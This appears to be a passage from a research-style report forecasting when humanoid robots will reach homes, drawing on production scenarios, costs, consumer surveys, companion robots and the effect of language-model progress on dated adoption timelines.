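| 750,000 (IDC's forecast, with no surge) | 37,500 | 2065 | 2038 |
| 1.5 million | 75,000 | 2048 | 2036 |
| 3 million | 150,000 | 2039 | End of 2034 |
| 5 million | 250,000 | 2036 | End of 2033 |
| 10 million | 500,000 | 2033 | Late 2032 |

Robots sold before the end of 2030 would bring the dates in the surge scenarios forward by only about two to five months if production keeps growing. Wear has a larger effect. If each robot lasts five years, American homes would need 260,000 new ones a year to stay at 1%. To supply that many, world production would have to be at least 5.2 million a year, so in the first four rows, production that stayed level would never reach the goal.

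The share of robots that goes to homes affects the result as much as the number of factories does. If that share were 60% instead of 20%, production of 1.5 million robots a year would supply nearly as many American households as 5 million does in the table.

The table also assumes that Americans can buy robots from anywhere. If the FCC's restriction stayed in place and few foreign makers won approval, factories in the United States would have to supply most of the 75,000 to 500,000 robots a year in the surge scenarios. Those totals are roughly 7 to 50 times what 1X planned to make in its first year.

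## What buyers pay and what they want

Sales of humanoids depend on whether people want them at the price, as well as on how many factories can build. Forecasts of demand often treat companion robots and chore robots as one product, but a companion has to talk well and move a little, while a chore robot needs skilled hands. Chinese families can already buy a small talking humanoid for the price of a phone, but nobody yet sells a humanoid that does a range of chores unaided.

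### Why company is the easier product

The essay *Humanity as a Service* argues that companionship is much easier for a robot than most physical work. Robots tend to fail when they touch things whose behavior is hard to model, and a companion robot hardly touches anything.

Mistakes also do less harm in conversation than in housework. If a companion mishears one sentence in 20, its owner can repeat it, but a robot that drops one plate in 20 will drop about one a day for a family that uses 20 plates daily.

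The body can be simpler too. Noetix's Bumi is 94 cm tall, weighs about 12 kg and runs for one to two hours on a charge, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). It can walk and dance, but it doesn't need the small finger gearboxes that could delay production of more dexterous robots. If its center of mass is a little over half its height, a fall releases about 58 joules, less than a quarter of the figure for NEO. Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026) describes a November software update with the same priorities, which concentrated on voice, dancing, everyday operation and coordination between several robots.

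Full-sized companions are also appearing. In June 2026 UBTECH launched the U1, a lifelike humanoid meant for company, and promised to donate 100 customized ones during the year to people such as older adults living alone. Customization can include copying a particular person's face and voice. UBTECH points out that China has more than 90 million adults living alone, but some of them may not be lonely, and many won't want a robot.

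A companion robot could therefore reach first sales, and perhaps mass adoption, years before a robot that can do chores goes on sale. Its maker has much less to solve in control, hands and safety. It is still unclear whether owners will keep talking to it after a few months.

### What chores cost a household

If a NEO bought for $20,000 lasts five years, the purchase price works out to $333 a month. Electricity for four hours of work a day adds about $4, at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. If repairs cost $1,000 a year after the three-year warranty ends, they add $33 a month averaged over the five years, bringing the total to about $370. Renting at $499 a month costs more, but the renter can return the robot when a better one comes out. If the robot lasted only three years, owning it would cost about $560 a month, and renting would be cheaper.

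Buyers could hire a human cleaner instead. At an assumed $40 an hour, $499 a month would buy about 12.5 hours of cleaning, or nearly three hours a week. To match that, the robot would have to do as much each day as a person does in 25 minutes, which would take it about 75 minutes at a third of a person's speed. If the owner also spent ten minutes a day clearing its path and correcting its mistakes, the robot would have to work about 105 minutes a day to make up for that time.

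NEO's battery would allow that much work, so the rent would be reasonable in an expensive city if the robot worked alone. Where a cleaner charges $20 an hour, the same $499 buys 25 hours of cleaning, and the robot would have to work almost two and a half hours a day to match that, even if it needed no help from its owner. Robots are therefore likely to make financial sense first where cleaners are expensive.

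A weekly cleaner and a home robot offer somewhat different services. The cleaner can scrub a bathroom. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) lists cleaning the bathroom and vacuuming among the jobs for which NEO needs a 1X employee in a headset. But a robot kept in the house could do the dishes every evening, and few families would hire a person for 20 minutes a night.

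Consumers can hire a robot by the visit instead of buying one. The startup Gatsby charges a flat $150 per cleaning in San Francisco, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*. That is the low end of the $150 to $300 that Gatsby says a human cleaning typically costs in the city. One visit took about three hours, which works out to about $50 an hour.

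At $30 an hour, Tau Robotics offers a clearer saving. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, is aiming partly at people who rarely or never hired cleaners, as Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco* reports. But the robots do only light work, such as vacuuming and wiping counters, and an adult has to stay home for the whole visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. People who want the cleaning done while they are at work therefore can't use the service.

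Sharing robots would also reduce the number that manufacturers need to build. A robot that made two visits a day, five days a week, could visit each of 20 homes once every two weeks. Tau's pilot is open to 1,000 homes, according to Maule in *Have your say*. At that rate, it would need about 50 robots. Serving 1% of American households would take about 65,000 robots, instead of 1.3 million if each home had its own.

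### How much remote help the rent covers

The rent also has to cover the cost of any human operators. The table shows how many minutes of help $499 buys at three assumed hourly costs. The last two columns are calculated after subtracting $333 a month for the robot itself, assuming it costs 1X the full $20,000 and lasts five years.

| Cost of an operator per hour | Minutes a month, whole fee | Minutes a month, after paying for the robot | Minutes a day, after paying for the robot |
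|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2,994 | 994 | 33 |
| $20 | 1,497 | 497 | 16 |
| $30 | 998 | 331 | 11 |

At $20 an hour, about 25 hours of help a month would use up the whole fee, and just over eight hours would use up what is left after paying for the robot. One slow session of folding laundry could easily use several days' worth of those hours. The remainder covers more hours if NEO costs 1X much less than its price, and fewer once the company has paid for charging, repairs and customer support.

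The time operators spend waiting for requests also costs money. If it takes up half of each shift, the minutes in the table fall by half. Families will tend to want help at the same times, and The Gadgeteer raises the case of an owner who wants laundry done at 9 p.m. on a Tuesday when no supervisor is awake. 1X could employ people in other time zones, but some customers may object to a stranger abroad looking around their home.

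Customers also need to know how much remote help they are paying for. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions* mentions critics who found the subscription terms unclear. The heaviest users would be the most expensive for 1X to serve if it offered unlimited help. If it capped the hours, customers who wanted laundry folded every day would soon have to rely on what NEO can do alone.

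### What people say they would pay

The best recent survey comes from Germany, where the digital industry association Bitkom surveyed a representative sample of 1,159 people by phone in mid-2026. Its *Smart Home* (2026) reports that 48% could imagine using an AI-controlled humanoid at home and 47% could not. More people ruled it out completely (27%) than were definitely in favor (18%).

Far fewer would pay a realistic price. In another Bitkom survey, from September 2026, 28% of Germans said they would pay €5,000 or more for a humanoid household helper, and only 5% said they would pay €10,000 or more (Matta, *5.000 Euro für einen Roboter, den es noch gar nicht gibt*).

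American answers show a similar drop. In January 2025, 38% of the 1,247 adults that YouGov polled online were interested in a household robot. But 52% of adults would pay at most $1,000, and another 24% between $1,001 and $5,000. Verasight's *Buying an Optimus-like robot assistant remains unlikely* reports that 11% of 1,000 adults surveyed that August were likely to buy such a robot and 73% were unlikely to.

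| Survey | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bitkom, mid-2026 | Using a humanoid at home | 48% could imagine it |
| YouGov, January 2025 | A robot for household tasks | 38% interested |
| Bitkom, September 2026 | Paying €5,000 or more | 28% would |
| Verasight, August 2025 | Buying a robot like Optimus | 11% likely |
| Bitkom, September 2026 | Paying €10,000 or more | 5% would |

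A good robot at €10,000 might reach mass adoption even if most of the public is uninterested, since five percent of German households is about two million homes. But that price will be hard to achieve if the parts alone still cost nearly $17,000 in 2030, as Bank of America expects.

The survey answers also overstate how many people will buy. In Verasight's survey, 3% were "extremely likely" to buy, which would be about 8 million American adults. Customers booked 10,000 NEOs in five days, about one for every 800 of those people, even though a booking required only a refundable $200 deposit. Some of the rest may be waiting for Optimus or for reviews, but most probably wouldn't spend $20,000.

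Meeting a robot might raise demand. *People Don't Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a survey in which 78% viewed humanoids negatively, but 88% of the few who had met one had a good impression of it. Their interest in buying was almost three times that of people who had seen humanoids only on a screen. Part of this difference must arise because people who go to see robots are already more interested in them. A company could find out how much by inviting randomly chosen people to meet one.

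### Which jobs people want done

People who want a humanoid mostly want it for housework. Among Germans open to having one, 87% would use it for tidying up, 77% for putting away groceries and 73% for cleaning. Only 49% mentioned laundry, the chore robot makers film most often. YouGov's American figures are higher, at 93% for floors, 87% for dishes and 86% for laundry.

In the Bitkom survey, 57% of respondents could imagine chatting with a humanoid, but only 14% thought one could replace social contacts for them. This suggests a large market for chore robots that talk and a smaller one for robots bought only for company. However, people may understate their interest in artificial friends because it is more embarrassing to admit than wanting help with chores.

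People are more divided about care. In both the German and the American survey, about 55% of those interested would accept a robot's help with people who need care. An older survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans’ attitudes toward robot caregivers*, found that 41% were interested in a robot caregiver, mainly to relieve their families and get better care. But Hale (2026), in *People are warming up to robots at work*, reports low trust in robots for jobs that require empathy. The essay on companions argues that the alternative is often a lonely nursing home with overworked staff. That is a fair argument for using robots for reminders and conversation, but not for lifting a frail person, which early robots probably won't be allowed to do.

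The human shape may put some buyers off. In Germany, 46% of respondents would find a humanlike robot in the home eerie, and the same share agreed that robots become creepier as they become more human. 53% worried about giving up control in their own home. A maker could address the eeriness by giving the robot a plainer face or a wheeled base, but the worry about control applies to any machine that makes its own decisions.

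### What families have bought so far

Sales are better evidence than surveys, but there have been few so far. Noetix sold more than 100 Bumis in the first hour and 500 within two days on the Chinese shopping site JD.com, according to *How China’s Noetix builds a humanoid robot cheaper than an iPhone* (Ngo, 2025). Those 500 are worth about $700,000 at the list price. That is a good start for a toy, but it is weak evidence of whether millions of families would buy one, and some of the buyers may have been schools or developers.

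Noetix is now trying to sell to ordinary parents. In June it signed a deal with a chain of children's stores, according to Gasgoo's *Focusing on Parent-Child Scenarios! Noetix Robotics, Kidswant Form Strategic Partnership* (2026). In October it confidentially filed to sell shares in Hong Kong, according to TechNode's *Affordable humanoid robot maker Noetix reportedly files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). If the listing goes ahead, the prospectus may show how many Bumis Noetix has sold and to whom, which would be the best public evidence yet about demand for small companion robots.

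Makers of larger humanoids still depend on business customers. Fortune (2026) reported that one Chinese company, Matrix, had about 1,000 orders for a robot priced at around $99,000. The buyers included coffee chains and hotels, which, unlike families, can charge the robot to an advertising budget.

### Pepper, Jibo and Moxie

Three earlier companion robots attracted plenty of buyers or publicity at first and then failed.

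In June 2015, the Japanese technology group SoftBank began selling consumers Pepper, a wheeled humanoid about 120 cm tall with a tablet on its chest. The first 1,000 sold out in a minute, although three years of fees brought the total cost to more than a million yen, several times the purchase price. SoftBank made about 27,000, many of which went to institutions, and stopped production in 2020 because demand was weak. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2025) describes Pepper as a social robot for schools, shops and elder care. Pepper had moving arms but couldn't do housework, and its conversation was limited and soon became repetitive. A modern language model would fix the conversation, but Pepper still couldn't do housework.

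Jibo was a tabletop robot with a swiveling head and no arms or legs. It raised more than $3 million from the public in 2014 but didn't ship until 2017, when it sold for $899. By then Amazon's smart speakers could answer questions and play music for a fraction of the price. The company closed, and in 2019 the robots played a message telling owners that the servers would soon shut down. Today's language models would make Jibo much better at conversation, but they would do the same for a cheap speaker, so companies selling companion robots still have to convince buyers that the body is worth the extra money.

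Embodied, the California company that made Moxie, a small robot for children, ran out of money in late 2024 when a funding round fell through. Moxie already used a language model, so poor conversation can't explain its end. Because the robots depended on the company's servers, they all "died", as *Humanity as a Service* puts it, and some parents had to explain this to their children. Embodied later released software that let owners with some technical skill run their own server.

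Language models can make this problem worse, because each conversation costs the maker money long after the sale. Suppose conversation costs the maker one cent a minute and a child talks to the robot for half an hour a day. The maker would pay about $9 a month, or nearly $550 over five years, for a robot that sold for $1,400. The maker needs a subscription, a steady supply of new customers or a model that runs on the robot.

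Running the model on the robot is the safest option for the owner. NEO's movement model already runs there, so a NEO might keep some of its abilities if 1X closed, but it would lose its remote operators, software updates and supply of spare tendons. Buying a $20,000 robot from a young company therefore carries a risk that buying a $20,000 car from an established one doesn't.

### Does a body make better company?

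Several controlled studies suggest that people respond better to a machine with a physical body, though none of those described here used a modern language model. In Kidd and Breazeal's *Robots at Home* (2008), people on a diet recorded their food and exercise with a small robot coach, a computer or a paper log. Those with the robot kept recording for nearly twice as long and felt closer to their coach. Jamy Li's 2015 review, *The Benefit of Being Physically Present*, covered 33 experiments and found that robots in the room were generally more persuasive and better liked than robots or characters on a screen.

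Even a simple robot can affect people. Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested Paro, a robotic seal, in a trial with 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Some residents got Paro, some got the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and some got usual care. Paro increased pleasure and reduced agitation more than usual care did. Its main advantage over the switched-off seal was that residents looked at it and talked to it more.

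These results support companion robots in general more than humanoids. The diet coach had no legs, and Paro is shaped like a seal. *Humanity as a Service* mentions owners of Roomba vacuums who refused a free replacement because they wanted their own machine repaired. People evidently get attached to robots with very simple bodies, so makers of talking humanoids have to compete with talking toys that cost much less to build.

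### Rivals that could satisfy demand first

Chatbot companions have far more users than humanoid robots do. Character.AI, a chatbot service for role-play, had about 28 million monthly users at its peak, hundreds of times the number of humanoids shipped so far in 2026. One in five American adults under 30 reports having had an ongoing friendship with a chatbot, according to a second YouGov survey. Euro Security reports that just under a fifth of people in Germany could imagine befriending a voice assistant. People who befriend chatbots might be the first to buy a companion robot, or they might be satisfied with a phone that they can take anywhere.

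For chores, single-task machines are cheaper than humanoids. In Sacra's *Laundry folding as first home robot*, Mike Xia, who runs the robotics company Anvil, guessed that some kind of laundry-folding setup would be available within a year. Xia thinks a $3,000 machine would be attractive even if it folded only half of a household's laundry. Over five years it would cost $50 a month, a tenth of NEO's rent. It could stand in one place and fold only laundry, so it wouldn't need to balance, climb stairs or recognize other household objects.

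Other machines already do some of the jobs people might buy a humanoid for. Cleaning floors is the job Americans most want a robot to do, and 33% of the people in Bitkom's survey already use a robot vacuum. For people who have trouble carrying things, Labrador Systems makes a motorized tray that moves meals and laundry around the house. The Gadgeteer lists the version closest to a consumer product at $1,500 plus $100 a month, or $125 a month over five years.

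Interested Germans want help with tidying most, and no single-task machine can pick up toys, clear a table and put the groceries away. Tidying takes arms and a base that can move between rooms, but not necessarily legs. The Chinese company UniX AI has announced commercial deliveries of Panther, a wheeled humanoid, and has shown it making beds, cleaning toilets and frying an egg. If Panther can do this in ordinary homes without an operator, families in single-floor homes would have little reason to wait for a robot that walks.

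## How the dates shift if language models stall or keep improving

Better language models would mostly affect two of the five conditions for a home humanoid, control and reliability. The robot's body, manufacturing and price would change more slowly. A breakthrough in 2027 could therefore bring forward the arrival of a robot that can do chores by years while barely changing when the first NEOs arrive.

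### Where better models save time

The most direct gain comes from putting a better model in control of the robot. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compared several language models on 42 RoboDojo tasks through the same interface. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about 22% of trials and ranked above 40 publicly available robot models. The older GPT-5.5 did much worse, so the improvement came from the model, not the software around it. Astra's unsafe movements forced the team to halt its trials on real robots.

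Better models may also need less of the touch data that Brooks says nobody has. 徐 describes a test at Tsinghua University in which Astra received a few demonstrations and the gripper's touch readings as pictures. Its average success on a touch benchmark rose from 76.3% with cameras alone to 93.8%. Its success at pulling out a key rose from 30% to 90%, because the pictures showed Astra which way the key had jammed. This suggests that a general model can make some use of touch sensors without training on thousands of hours of touch recordings, though it doesn't show that a robot could do up buttons.

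Language models can also save engineering work. Cai and colleagues report in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* that Astra wrote its own description of one wheeled robot by reading the maker's documents and querying the sensors and controllers, without moving the robot. In a pilot study for *VICTR* (2026), Astra wrote the program that sent targets to a robot arm 30 times a second and enforced safety stops. A maker that changes a joint every few months has to redo this kind of work after each change.

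Language models can also produce training data. According to 徐, a student in Ningbo gave Astra a single instruction, and it worked in a simulator for a day and a half until it had trained a robot hand to spin a pen. Others use Astra to label recordings, which NVIDIA estimates would cost about $88.50 per hour of video at the model's highest reasoning setting. If 1,000 NEO owners generated a total of 1,000 hours of video a week, 1X would pay $88,500 a week to label it, which is expensive today but would be trivial after a couple of years of falling prices.

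Progress also attracts investors, whose money pays for robots, factories and data. That effect can reverse, as some robotics companies found in the autumn of 2026.

### What a better model speeds up little at first

A language model can design a gearbox in an afternoon, but a supplier still has to buy the grinding machines, install them and train people to run them. Building a new factory takes from six months in China to more than two years in the West. Standards committees also set their own schedules. Denain and Rivière expect capable robots to speed up robot production, but only after the first few waves.

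Some wear tests are already fast. A robot finger that bends 2,400 times a day would bend about 4.4 million times in five years of housework. A rig that bends it once a second would reach that total in 51 days, and better AI would hardly shorten the test. Grease, detergent and dust act more slowly, and engineers can only partly reproduce their effects on a rig.

Rare accidents take much longer to rule out. As a rule of thumb, a maker that wants 95% confidence that its robots cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours needs to run them for three million hours without one. At two hours a day, that would take 100 robots 41 years and 10,000 robots five months. A maker therefore has to build a large fleet before it can show that the fleet is safe, however good the software is. Simulation can reduce accidents, but it can't show that they are this rare.

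### What a $55 task might cost in two years

According to 徐, in one of the tests by Cai and colleagues, Astra took more than four hours and $55 to put a pen in a pen holder, a task that takes a person a few seconds.

Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, the pen task would cost about $4 after one year and $0.33 after two. A person paid $30 an hour who does the task in five seconds costs about four cents, which the robot would match in a little under three years.

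The table repeats the calculation with slower rates. The last rate comes from Roodman and Bye's comparison of AI with computing power, whose price falls about a sixth as fast on a logarithmic scale.

| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | After one year | After two years | Years until the task costs four cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Average for fixed benchmark scores | $4.23 | $0.33 | 2.8 |
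| 7-fold | Slow end of the range for game puzzles | $7.86 | $1.12 | 3.7 |
| 4.7-fold | Scores that models first reached two years earlier | $11.70 | $2.49 | 4.6 |
| 1.5-fold | Computing power alone | $37 | $24 | 18 |

Robot control may well follow one of the slower rates. The 13-fold figure comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which involves a robot. The price of a given score also falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and then the decline slows. Much of the saving comes from small models matching what only large ones could do before. In Roodman and Bye's example, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the earlier o3 on a science exam at less than a seven-hundredth of the price. It is unclear whether small models will match Astra's skill with robots as easily.

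A reader of their post also objected that the price of a benchmark answer leaves out retries, checks and the person who approves the result, which may cost more than the answer in real-world work. When a robot retries a task, it adds wear to its motors and sometimes breaks the object it is handling.

The hourly cost is already low. The pen task cost $55 and took more than four hours, which is less than $14 an hour and under half of what Tau Robotics charges for its remotely operated housekeeper. The task was expensive because it took so long, so making Astra faster matters at least as much as making it cheaper.

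### How quickly the delay could shrink

On the Ember-0 benchmark, the average wait for a prediction fell from 15 seconds with GPT-6 Astra to 10.1 seconds with GPT-6.2 Astra, about two and a half months later. If the wait kept falling at that rate, nearly sevenfold a year, it would be about 1.5 seconds in late 2027 and 0.2 seconds in late 2028. But two measurements are too few to establish a trend, and if the wait halved each year instead, it would be 2.5 seconds in late 2028.

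Gains may come quickly. Xu Huazhe, a Tsinghua professor who runs a robotics startup, said that Astra thinks for about as long before a simple movement as before a complicated one. A version that skipped most of the thinking on easy steps could be much faster without new hardware.

Other ways of cutting cost won't reduce delay. A data center can lower the price of an answer by serving many customers at once, but this doesn't shorten the wait and can lengthen it. The model also generates its reasoning one token after another, so extra chips shorten the delay only up to a point. The signal's trip to the data center and back also takes up a good part of the 0.1 seconds a robot has to react when something slips.

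Even if the language model answered instantly, the robot would still need time to move. The G1 in the tests by Cai and colleagues spent about 90% of each run waiting, which would leave about six minutes of movement in an hour-long run. If the waiting shrank 13-fold, that run would take about ten minutes, only a sixfold speedup. A second 13-fold cut would save just four more minutes.

Language models would need to respond much faster to control factory robots directly. 徐 gives 37 seconds as the time available to load a part on a BMW production line. NVIDIA measured an average of 18.56 seconds per call when Astra controlled a robot directly, so two calls would use up all the available time. Housework can be done more slowly. Few families would mind if the dishes took an hour, as long as the robot didn't drop any while waiting for instructions. If a fast local model controlled the robot's grip,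 an answer from the language model every second or two might be good enough for housework.

### How to turn assumptions into dates

The dates in the three scenarios below are illustrations, not published forecasts. They follow from a set of assumptions, and different assumptions would move them by years.

Here, first sales covers only full-sized humanoids for housework, such as NEO, and a chore-capable robot has to finish 95% of its chores.

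Mass adoption here means two million homes worldwide with one robot each, ignoring robots that wear out. If 20% to 60% of humanoids go to homes, makers have to build 3.3 to 10 million robots to reach that number. The count starts when a robot that can do chores goes on sale, because few families will buy one for housework before then.

### Scenario 1: general models stop improving

Suppose the best general models stop improving after late 2026, but robotics companies keep collecting data and training specialized models, and chips keep getting cheaper.

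The date of first sales would hardly change, because 1X has designed NEO, opened a factory and hired operators. A shortage of money could delay deliveries, so the range runs from December 2026 to the end of 2027.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is a reasonable starting point for estimating when robots will reach the chore-capable milestone. In April 2026 it succeeded in 60% to 80% of new tasks, or roughly 70%. If a chore consists of three such tasks in a row, the robot has to succeed at each one 98.3% of the time to finish 95% of its chores. The failure rate per task would then have to fall from about 30% to 1.7%, a little over four halvings. Robots would reach the milestone in mid-2032 if developers halve the failure rate every 18 months, or in late 2038 if each halving takes three years.

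Those halving times are guesses. Physical Intelligence scored π0.5 and π0.7 in different ways, so we can't use their scores to measure how fast the failure rate is falling. The calculation also starts from arms with simple grippers, and a robot on legs would probably take longer than one on wheels.

Some researchers argue that better language models aren't what home robots need. *VICTR* describes a way for a vision-language-action model to learn from demonstrations without retraining. In its pilot study, with five attempts per task and condition, demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5. *VICTR* concludes that Astra already plans well but is limited by physical execution, where specialized models still do better. Chen Boyuan, a startup founder, reached a similar view after a robot run by GPT-6 took 40 minutes to an hour to pick up a cup. Chen told a conference that robots need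 their own foundation model, according to 徐.

If they are right, a stall in chatbots would delay robotics less than the dates here suggest. But both address which kind of model should control a robot, and neither predicts when robots will reach homes. Specialized models have also benefited from general ones. RT-2, for example, began as a language model that could interpret images, so a stall would remove one source of better starting points for robot models.

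If makers are building 750,000 humanoids a year (IDC's forecast for 2030) when the chore-capable robot appears, and output then doubles every two years, building 3.3 to 10 million robots would take another 2.7 to 5 years. Mass adoption would then come between 2035 and 2043.

Talking robots could reach consumers first, because today's models already converse well and a small companion doesn't need skilled hands. If half of those 750,000 humanoids went to homes as companions from the end of 2030, and output doubled every two years, two million homes would have one by the end of 2033, though families may not want that many.

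### Scenario 2: progress continues at its recent pace

The best evidence of the recent pace on whole chores is BEHAVIOR, the simulated household benchmark. Its top success rate rose from 12.4% in 2025 to 37% in October 2026. This projection uses the odds, the number of successes per failure, because a percentage extended in a straight line would soon pass 100%. The odds rose from 0.14 to 0.59, about fourfold in roughly a year. If they keep rising that fast, the success rate will be 71% in late 2027, 91% in late 2028 and 95% in early 2029.

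Single actions would reach that level much sooner. The odds of success on Ember-0 nearly tripled between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and three more increases of that size would raise the success rate to about 94% in mid-2027. Households would notice the improvement, but the robot would still fail at most chores that take dozens of actions.

Early 2029 is therefore the beginning of the range. BEHAVIOR stops the clock while the model computes, and its winning systems learned from demonstrations that a household wouldn't have. Makers also have to run trials in real homes and build hands that last. Allowing up to three and a half years for all this gives 2029 to 2032 for a robot that can do chores. Jia Peng, a co-founder of the Chinese company 至简动力, gave a similar estimate in September 2026 of three to five years before such models do productive work, according to 徐.

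First sales fall between December 2026 and mid-2027, which allows 1X to miss its deadline by six months.

Because demand rises faster than in a stall, we assume output starts at 750,000 robots a year and doubles every year. Building 3.3 to 10 million then takes 2 to 3.4 years, which puts mass adoption between 2031 and 2036.

### Scenario 3: AI automates AI research

The third scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. It defines this as the point where an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give up its AI ones. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks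 before 2028.

Three months earlier, the most optimistic member of the team had given the first event only even odds of happening before 2029. The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. This would mean that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

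Lifland and colleagues then projected this forward in several ways. Their main model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure, has a median of February 2027. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extending the productivity gains reported by AI company staff gives mid-2028. The methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but most of them rely on data from the same company.

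The estimate is also less certain than the headline suggests. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) points out that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, and at 1.1 there would be very little speed-up to explain. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power wasn't responsible, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. Under the group's own model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4%, so either AI research has advanced faster than the group expected or the measurement is wrong.

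If the forecast is right, thousands of AI researchers could work on robot control from late 2027. They could write simulators, shrink Astra's skills into a model small enough for the robot's own computer, and look for ways to learn more from each hour of data. If AI takes over the research in mid-2027 and needs a year to produce and test the software, an update could make an existing robot chore-capable in mid-2028. If AI doesn't take over the research until mid-2028, and makers then have to redesign the hands and run long home trials, the milestone would slip to 2031.

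The first sales would come at the same time as in the second scenario, because the researchers would not yet have done anything useful.

Demand would jump once a robot could do most manual work. If makers were already building 500,000 humanoids a year by then and tripled output yearly, they would need about two to three years to build enough for two million homes, which would put mass adoption between 2030 and 2034. That growth rate is roughly what Denain and Rivière give for American fighter planes in the Second World War. A superintelligent AI running the expansion might get around the shortage of gearboxes, perhaps by designing a robot that needs fewer of them, but it would still have to wait for the new machines to be built.

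| Milestone | 1: General models stall | 2: Recent pace continues | 3: AI automates AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sales | December 2026 to end of 2027 | December 2026 to mid-2027 | December 2026 to mid-2027 |
| Chore-capable robot | 2032–2038 | 2029–2032 | 2028–2031 |
| Mass adoption for housework | 2035–2043 | 2031–2036 | 2030–2034 |

A stall delays a chore-capable robot by three to six years compared with the second scenario, while automated AI research brings it forward by about one year. That gain is small because, by 2028, software would no longer be the last of the five conditions to be met.

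### Wang's optimism and Lee's doubts

Wang Xingxing of Unitree predicts faster progress than even the third column shows. Wang's prediction that GPT-7 could solve robot control in 2027 rests on what Unitree saw when it connected a robot to a GPT model. With no training by the company, the robot recognized a palette, changed paints and washed its brushes, according to 徐. That is impressive for a model that nobody had built for robots, but an error of a few millimeters that would barely affect a painting would stop a robot from inserting a plug.

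Few researchers seem willing to go that far. At a robotics conference in Pittsburgh in the autumn, someone asked more than 100 of them about Astra. According to an investor whom 徐 quotes, about a third thought robotics research was finished, but the largest group saw the model as a tool.

Wang's forecast also covers only control. If GPT-7 did solve control in 2027, the third scenario's wait for hands, trials and factories would start sooner, and 2028 would become more likely than 2031. Solving control wouldn't by itself put robots in millions of homes.

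The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects the physical part to be slow even with good software. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, debate when AI systems could keep themselves running without any people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years.

Lee estimates that it takes 10 to 20 years to go from a working robot prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines. Lee bases this partly on Starship, whose small robots deliver lunches on university campuses. They worked well when Lee visited one campus six years earlier, and they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still far from common. Lee suspects that repairs, labor and thin profits held them back, since the technology already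 worked.

Lee's main concern is repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless to a customer, however good its language model is. Manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but it is hard to predict how quickly reliability will improve. Ten years ago Waymo's cars handled 99% of situations, and nobody could say how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

Cotra replied that the main obstacle is the robots' brains, as it was with self-driving cars. Makers already build thousands of humanoids a year, so if software became good enough to run today's bodies, many would already be available. Cotra also asked Lee whether, once the bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year, forecasters should extrapolate that growth, as they do for solar panels and batteries. Lee agreed about manufacturing but not about repair.

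The two are closer on home robots than their main forecasts suggest, because mass adoption needs far fewer machines than an economy without people. In the first scenario's slow growth, output starts at 750,000 robots a year and doubles every two years. Makers would have built 100 million robots after 11 years and a billion after about 18, which almost matches Lee's range of 10 to 20 years. On the same path, two million homes would have a robot within five years. Someone can therefore accept Lee's estimate and still expect mass adoption soon after the first robot that really works. Lee's point that nobody knows when that robot will arrive is harder to answer.

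Lee also argues that if humanoids became cheap and reliable but kept clumsy hands, people could still get a lot out of them by redesigning machines with bigger knobs. Households could likewise use plastic cups and handles that a gripper can hold. The software then wouldn't need to be as capable, which matters most if language models stall.

Lee and Cotra each named evidence that would change their mind. Lee would conclude that the skepticism was wrong if the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, grew rapidly. Shipments more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, but most of those robots dance, greet people or serve in laboratories, so this only weakly matches the growth Lee had in mind. Cotra would push the date back if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, but so far it has advanced. Cotra also wants a graph of how robot hands improve over time, which would be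 more useful for predicting when home robots will arrive than almost any language-model benchmark.

### How the money could run out

Astra made robots look more promising but also made it harder for some robotics companies to raise money. Funding in the field fell in September 2026, 徐 reports, and investors now ask whether a general-purpose model will replace what a startup is building. Zhu Zheng, a co-founder of GigaAI, which makes the SeeLight S1, said companies like GigaAI had only one or two years before language-model companies might absorb them.

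Astra was only one of the causes. Regulators had already become stricter with humanoid makers that wanted to list their shares, and sales had fallen behind the companies' valuations. Astra came out on September 3, so a fall that month must partly reflect decisions investors had made earlier. AI shares then dropped sharply in the autumn. 徐 wrote before the worst of it, in November, so the effect of that drop on robotics startups is harder to judge. Falling share prices usually make private investors more cautious, since they hope to sell their stakes on the stock market later.

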